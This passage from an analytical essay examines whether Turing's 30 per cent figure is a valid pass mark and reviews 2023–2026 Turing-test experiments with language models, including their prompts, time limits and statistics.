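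Much of the dispute over the number comes from disagreement about what passing would show. Korb presents Turing as claiming that a machine able to fool people into thinking it human must be at least as intelligent as a normal human. He believes that passing a genuine Turing test would be enough to start the technological singularity, a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving themselves. Copeland regards success in the game as arguably sufficient for thinking, though not necessary. Anyone who holds views like these has to conclude that a mark Eugene can reach is wrong.

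Warwick and Shah accuse Shanahan of arguing that the test can't have been passed because human-level AI is still far away. They argue instead that passing does not require human-level intelligence, because Eugene reached the mark and plainly lacks it. In their view, a pass shows that a machine can manage a short conversation, but is not evidence about whether it is conscious. They add that a switched-off computer could pass by staying silent, though nobody would call it intelligent.

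This makes a low mark easier to accept, but it is hard to reconcile with Turing's paper, where he calls the game a "criterion for 'thinking'". Warwick and Shah answer by quoting Turing's question whether machines may do something that deserves the name of thinking but is very different from what a man does. They take this to show that he was never concerned with human-like thinking. But Turing was discussing the complaint that the game is unfair to machines that do badly because their thinking is too unlike ours for them to imitate a man. He replied that the complaint need not trouble us if a machine plays satisfactorily anyway. His remark explains why failure proves little, without reducing what a pass would prove.

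Warwick and Shah's own position has also shifted. In their report on the 2014 contest, they say one could argue from Turing's statements and Eugene's score that the hidden entity thinks, or that the score proves no more than the saying about whatever looks and quacks like a duck. In their later defence, they stated without qualification that Turing set the pass mark at 30 per cent. In *Into the Intro*, the opening of their book on the contests, Shah and Warwick (2016) call 30 per cent "one interpretation" of his work. Shah described the 2014 result as a first challenge overcome in her interview with Cambridge University Press, but conceded that even this depends on how one interprets a single statement, ignoring what Turing said before and after it. Copeland had made much the same complaint two years earlier.

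### Thirty per cent without Turing's authority

The textual evidence supports reading the 30 per cent figure as a forecast, probably of a performance that Turing would have found satisfactory, and it contains no statement that 30 per cent is the least a machine must achieve. This does not settle whether 30 per cent is a sensible mark, although both sides argued as if it would. A mark can be useful even if Turing did not set it, and he could have set a bad one, because nobody had yet run such a contest and he had no data from which to choose a figure.

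A fixed mark is practical because organisers can publish it in advance, as the University of Reading did in 2014, and don't need to run a second experiment with men and women to determine it. A mark below chance level can also show progress by machines that judges still identify more often than not.

A pass mark of 25 or 40 per cent would have the same advantages. Warwick and Shah give a practical argument for the five-minute limit, but for the 30 per cent they appeal to Turing. Without his authority, they would need to explain what a machine that scores 31 per cent can do that one scoring 29 per cent can't.

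## Language models and the 30 per cent mark, 2023 to 2026

Language models began to exceed the 30 per cent mark in 2023. These programs generate text from statistical patterns in very large collections of writing, and they converse far better than Eugene Goostman did. Most researchers who tested them did not count 30 per cent as a pass.

### The first scores above the mark

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest test, an online game run by the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Players chatted for two minutes with one hidden partner, then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. They recognised bots 60 per cent of the time and mistook them for people the other 40 per cent.

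Jannai and colleagues quote Turing's sentence at the head of their paper, but treat it as a forecast rather than a pass mark, and say it has been "partially borne out". They compare Turing's 70 per cent with the players' 68 per cent accuracy across all games, including those between two people, some of whom pretended to be bots. The 60 per cent accuracy in games against bots is the fairer comparison, although these games were shorter than Turing's five minutes.

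Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a two-party test with a five-minute limit on a public website. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that the results of OpenAI's GPT-4 depended heavily on the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 per cent of 855 games with the best prompt and in 6 per cent of 18 games with the worst. They judged the hidden humans to be human 66 per cent of the time.

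At least five combinations of GPT-4 with a prompt and settings scored above 30 per cent. Jones and Bergen accepted that some had met "Turing's criterion", but doubted that 30 per cent was an appropriate benchmark. They considered two others, the chance level and the rate at which judges recognise real people as human. They noted that a program could reach the chance level by saying nothing, if the judges then guessed. The human rate may be unfair to the machine, because it has to deceive the judges while the human only has to be honest. GPT-4 with its best prompt was close to the chance level and well short of the human rate, and they called the outcome ambiguous.

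A year later, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) settled on a pass mark of 50 per cent. They call the 30 per cent benchmark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. In their two-party experiment with 500 participants, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and the hidden humans 67 per cent of the time.

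The title overstates the result. Judges called real people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. If they saw equal numbers of each, judges with these error rates would be right between 56 and 57 per cent of the time. The judges were also biased towards answering "human", which distorts the scores in a two-party test.

### The three-party study

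A three-party test removes this problem, because the judge has to choose one player as the human. Jones and Bergen released such a study as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published an extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in May 2026. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. They recruited 126 undergraduates at their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human.

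The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes in total. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave some background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

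The table shows how often judges chose each system as the human, in per cent. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are OpenAI models, LLaMa-3.1 is Meta's, and ELIZA is Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
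| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes unless judges pick it as the human significantly less often than they pick the real human, so it can pass with a score below 50 per cent if chance could easily explain the shortfall. They also required judges to do significantly better than chance against ELIZA, since judges who guessed at random would let every machine pass. The judges met that condition, and both models passed in both groups when given the persona. Without the persona, they passed with the Prolific judges but failed with the undergraduates.

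The rule is stricter than the 30 per cent mark in any experiment of reasonable size. In 100 games, a machine would need about 42 wins to avoid falling significantly below 50 per cent on a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level. In 30 games it would need 11, one more than the organisers credited to Eugene in 2014. But the required share of wins falls with fewer games, and in ten games two wins would be enough. The ELIZA condition offers some protection against this, because an experiment that small would usually also fail to show that judges could recognise ELIZA.

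The choice of rule made little difference to these results. Within each of the two groups of judges, the systems that scored above 30 per cent were the same ones that passed under Jones and Bergen's rule. The rules gave different results only when the groups were combined. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 without the persona then scored 36 and 38 per cent, above 30 but significantly below 50.

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is also odd because a machine that nobody could tell from a person should score about 50. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, had objected to Jones and Bergen's 2024 result on these grounds, arguing that a machine beating real people is a sign of a badly run experiment. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each player with their own idea of a person, and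 a model can fit that idea better than a real stranger does. This seems plausible, because the winning persona was designed to appeal to such expectations and the hidden humans had no script.

### ELIZA's distance from the mark

ELIZA's 23 per cent is only seven points short of the 30 per cent mark, and it was not a chance result, since the program had scored 22 per cent in both of Jones and Bergen's earlier experiments. The Prolific judges chose it as the human in 20 of 73 games, and two more wins would have put it above 30 per cent with that group.

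It could have passed in a contest as small as the one in 2014. A program with a 23 per cent chance of fooling a judge would get ten or more wrong verdicts out of thirty about 14 per cent of the time. At the Prolific judges' rate of 27 per cent, the chance rises to about 29 per cent.

Rahimov and colleagues take ELIZA's score as evidence that the test environment was flawed and unrepresentative. Jones and Bergen concede that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but they found that many judged ELIZA to be human because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One judge thought an AI would not be so rude. If this explanation is right, ELIZA benefited from the contrast with polite modern chatbots and might have scored lower before people had used them.

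### Whether five minutes is enough

Rahimov and colleagues argue that short, simple tests are too easy for machines. To show this, they gave the same small Llama model two tests. In the simple one, a judge chatted with a single hidden player for two minutes. In the enhanced one, the judge had five minutes to question the model and a hidden human side by side. The judge and the human both earned a bonus if the judge was right, and a quiz screened out inattentive participants.

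With a prompt telling it to act human, the model fooled 23 of 41 judges in the simple test (56 per cent) and 9 of 31 in the enhanced test (29 per cent). Without the prompt, it fooled 13 of 41 (32 per cent) and 2 of 29 (7 per cent). With or without the prompt, the model exceeded the 30 per cent mark in the simple test and fell short in the enhanced test, though the prompted model fell short by only one verdict.

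However, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of time, because five minutes shared between two players is about two and a half minutes each, hardly more than in the simple test. The second player, the bonus and the quiz are likelier reasons for the difference. In addition, every hidden player in the simple test was a machine, so a judge inclined to answer "human" was bound to be wrong.

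Jones and Bergen's first defence of five minutes is that Turing named that length. Jones repeated this defence in a post on the day of publication, but added that five minutes "turns out to feel quite short". Popular AI (2026) reproduces the post in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*. The defence is selective, since Jones and Bergen had dismissed as arbitrary the 30 per cent figure, which Turing gave in the same sentence. Their results provide a better argument, since five minutes was long enough for judges to recognise ELIZA.

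Jones and Bergen also repeated the test with a fixed length of fifteen minutes and added the results to the PNAS version. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Both language models passed. In 396 games with 205 Prolific participants, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

The extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1 had scored 65 per cent in the five-minute test and ELIZA 27 per cent. Both scores fell by about ten points, though either drop could be due to chance. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because GPT-5 replaced a different model.

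### No time limit, and a mark set by men

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues dropped the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), whose results they first released in 2025. The group, which includes Diane Proudfoot, follows Copeland's reading of the 1950 paper, so it ran both the machine's game and the man-woman game. It ran each game 37 times, in person at the University of Canterbury, with different participants every time. The judges gave their verdicts by sticking labels on two laptops.

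The judges identified the model, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. In the game between a man and a woman they were right in only 16 of 37, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. On Copeland's reading, 57 per cent is the score a machine has to match, almost twice the 30 per cent mark. The figure is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 41 to 72 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the men's result and chance, and said there was no statistical reason to prefer one benchmark to another. They still recommend the comparison with men because it is closer to Turing's idea. GPT-4-Turbo fails by any of these standards.

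Judges took about 14 minutes on average to decide about the machine, and about 24 minutes in the man-woman game. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. They point out that a chatbot can use up limited time with long answers, so the judge can ask fewer questions.

Their data give this explanation little support. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and the judge was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. This is weak evidence either way, because a judge who spots the machine early has no reason to continue. The prompt is at least as good an explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer formally and in no more than two sentences, whereas Jones and Bergen's successful models used slang. Without the persona, GPT-4o scored 21 per cent in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

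### The Finnish test and its undecided verdicts

A Finnish experiment also had no time limit, but the model passed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in 36 three-party games. They had predicted that it would fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They asked the model to write its own prompt rather than writing a persona for it. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model.

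Judges chose which player was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Segersven and Henttonen counted any verdict with a confidence of 1 as undecided. Of the final verdicts, 17 were correct (47 per cent), 16 incorrect (44 per cent) and 3 undecided (8 per cent). They then calculated an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, 0 if the judges perform at chance and −1 if every judge is wrong. In this case it is (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or about 0.03. The model passes if the ratio does not differ significantly from zero.

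An undecided verdict adds nothing to the numerator but counts in the denominator, so it pulls the ratio towards zero. This is equivalent to counting it as half right and half wrong. Warwick and Shah counted every "unsure" as a full error. By their method the Finnish misidentification rate would be 53 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if the undecided verdicts are split. The choice of method makes little difference for ChatGPT 5.2 but made a large difference for Eugene. The 2014 verdicts on Eugene, treated as a forced choice with ties as undecided, give a ratio of 0.57, far from chance.

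The Finnish result is uncertain because it rests on only 36 games. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges' long-run accuracy could be from 35 to 68 per cent. Segersven and Henttonen also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether their judges could recognise a machine at all. The judges' reasons suggest that many relied on misleading cues. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds of questions, and were right in only two of them.

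The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, partly because they were also answering someone else's questions. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and the two-minute chats of *Human or Not?* had about as many exchanges. A time limit is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a judge has questioned a machine. Of the tests that language models passed, Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games gave the judges the most evidence, with a median of 22 messages per conversation.

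### Who still uses 30 per cent

None of these conversational experiments used 30 per cent to decide whether a model had passed. Jones and Bergen do not mention the figure in the main text of the PNAS paper. Rahimov and colleagues come closest. They report that later readers often let a machine pass if no more than 66.7 to 70 per cent of judges identify it, but they do not say what threshold they apply to their own results.

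Other sources mostly treat the number as a forecast again. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (2025) describes *Human or Not?* as fulfilling Turing's prediction almost exactly, about twenty years late. The newsletter Popular AI compares Turing's 70 per cent with the 27 per cent accuracy of judges facing GPT-4.5, but doesn't call either figure a pass mark. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), Arita, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether people could tell AI-written art criticism from that of human experts. They mention Eugene's 33 per cent only as a disputed milestone, and say a machine passes Turing's test if the judge cannot reliably tell it from a person. These examples are too few to show that contests and newspapers have given up the mark, but they show that researchers can report a pass without it.
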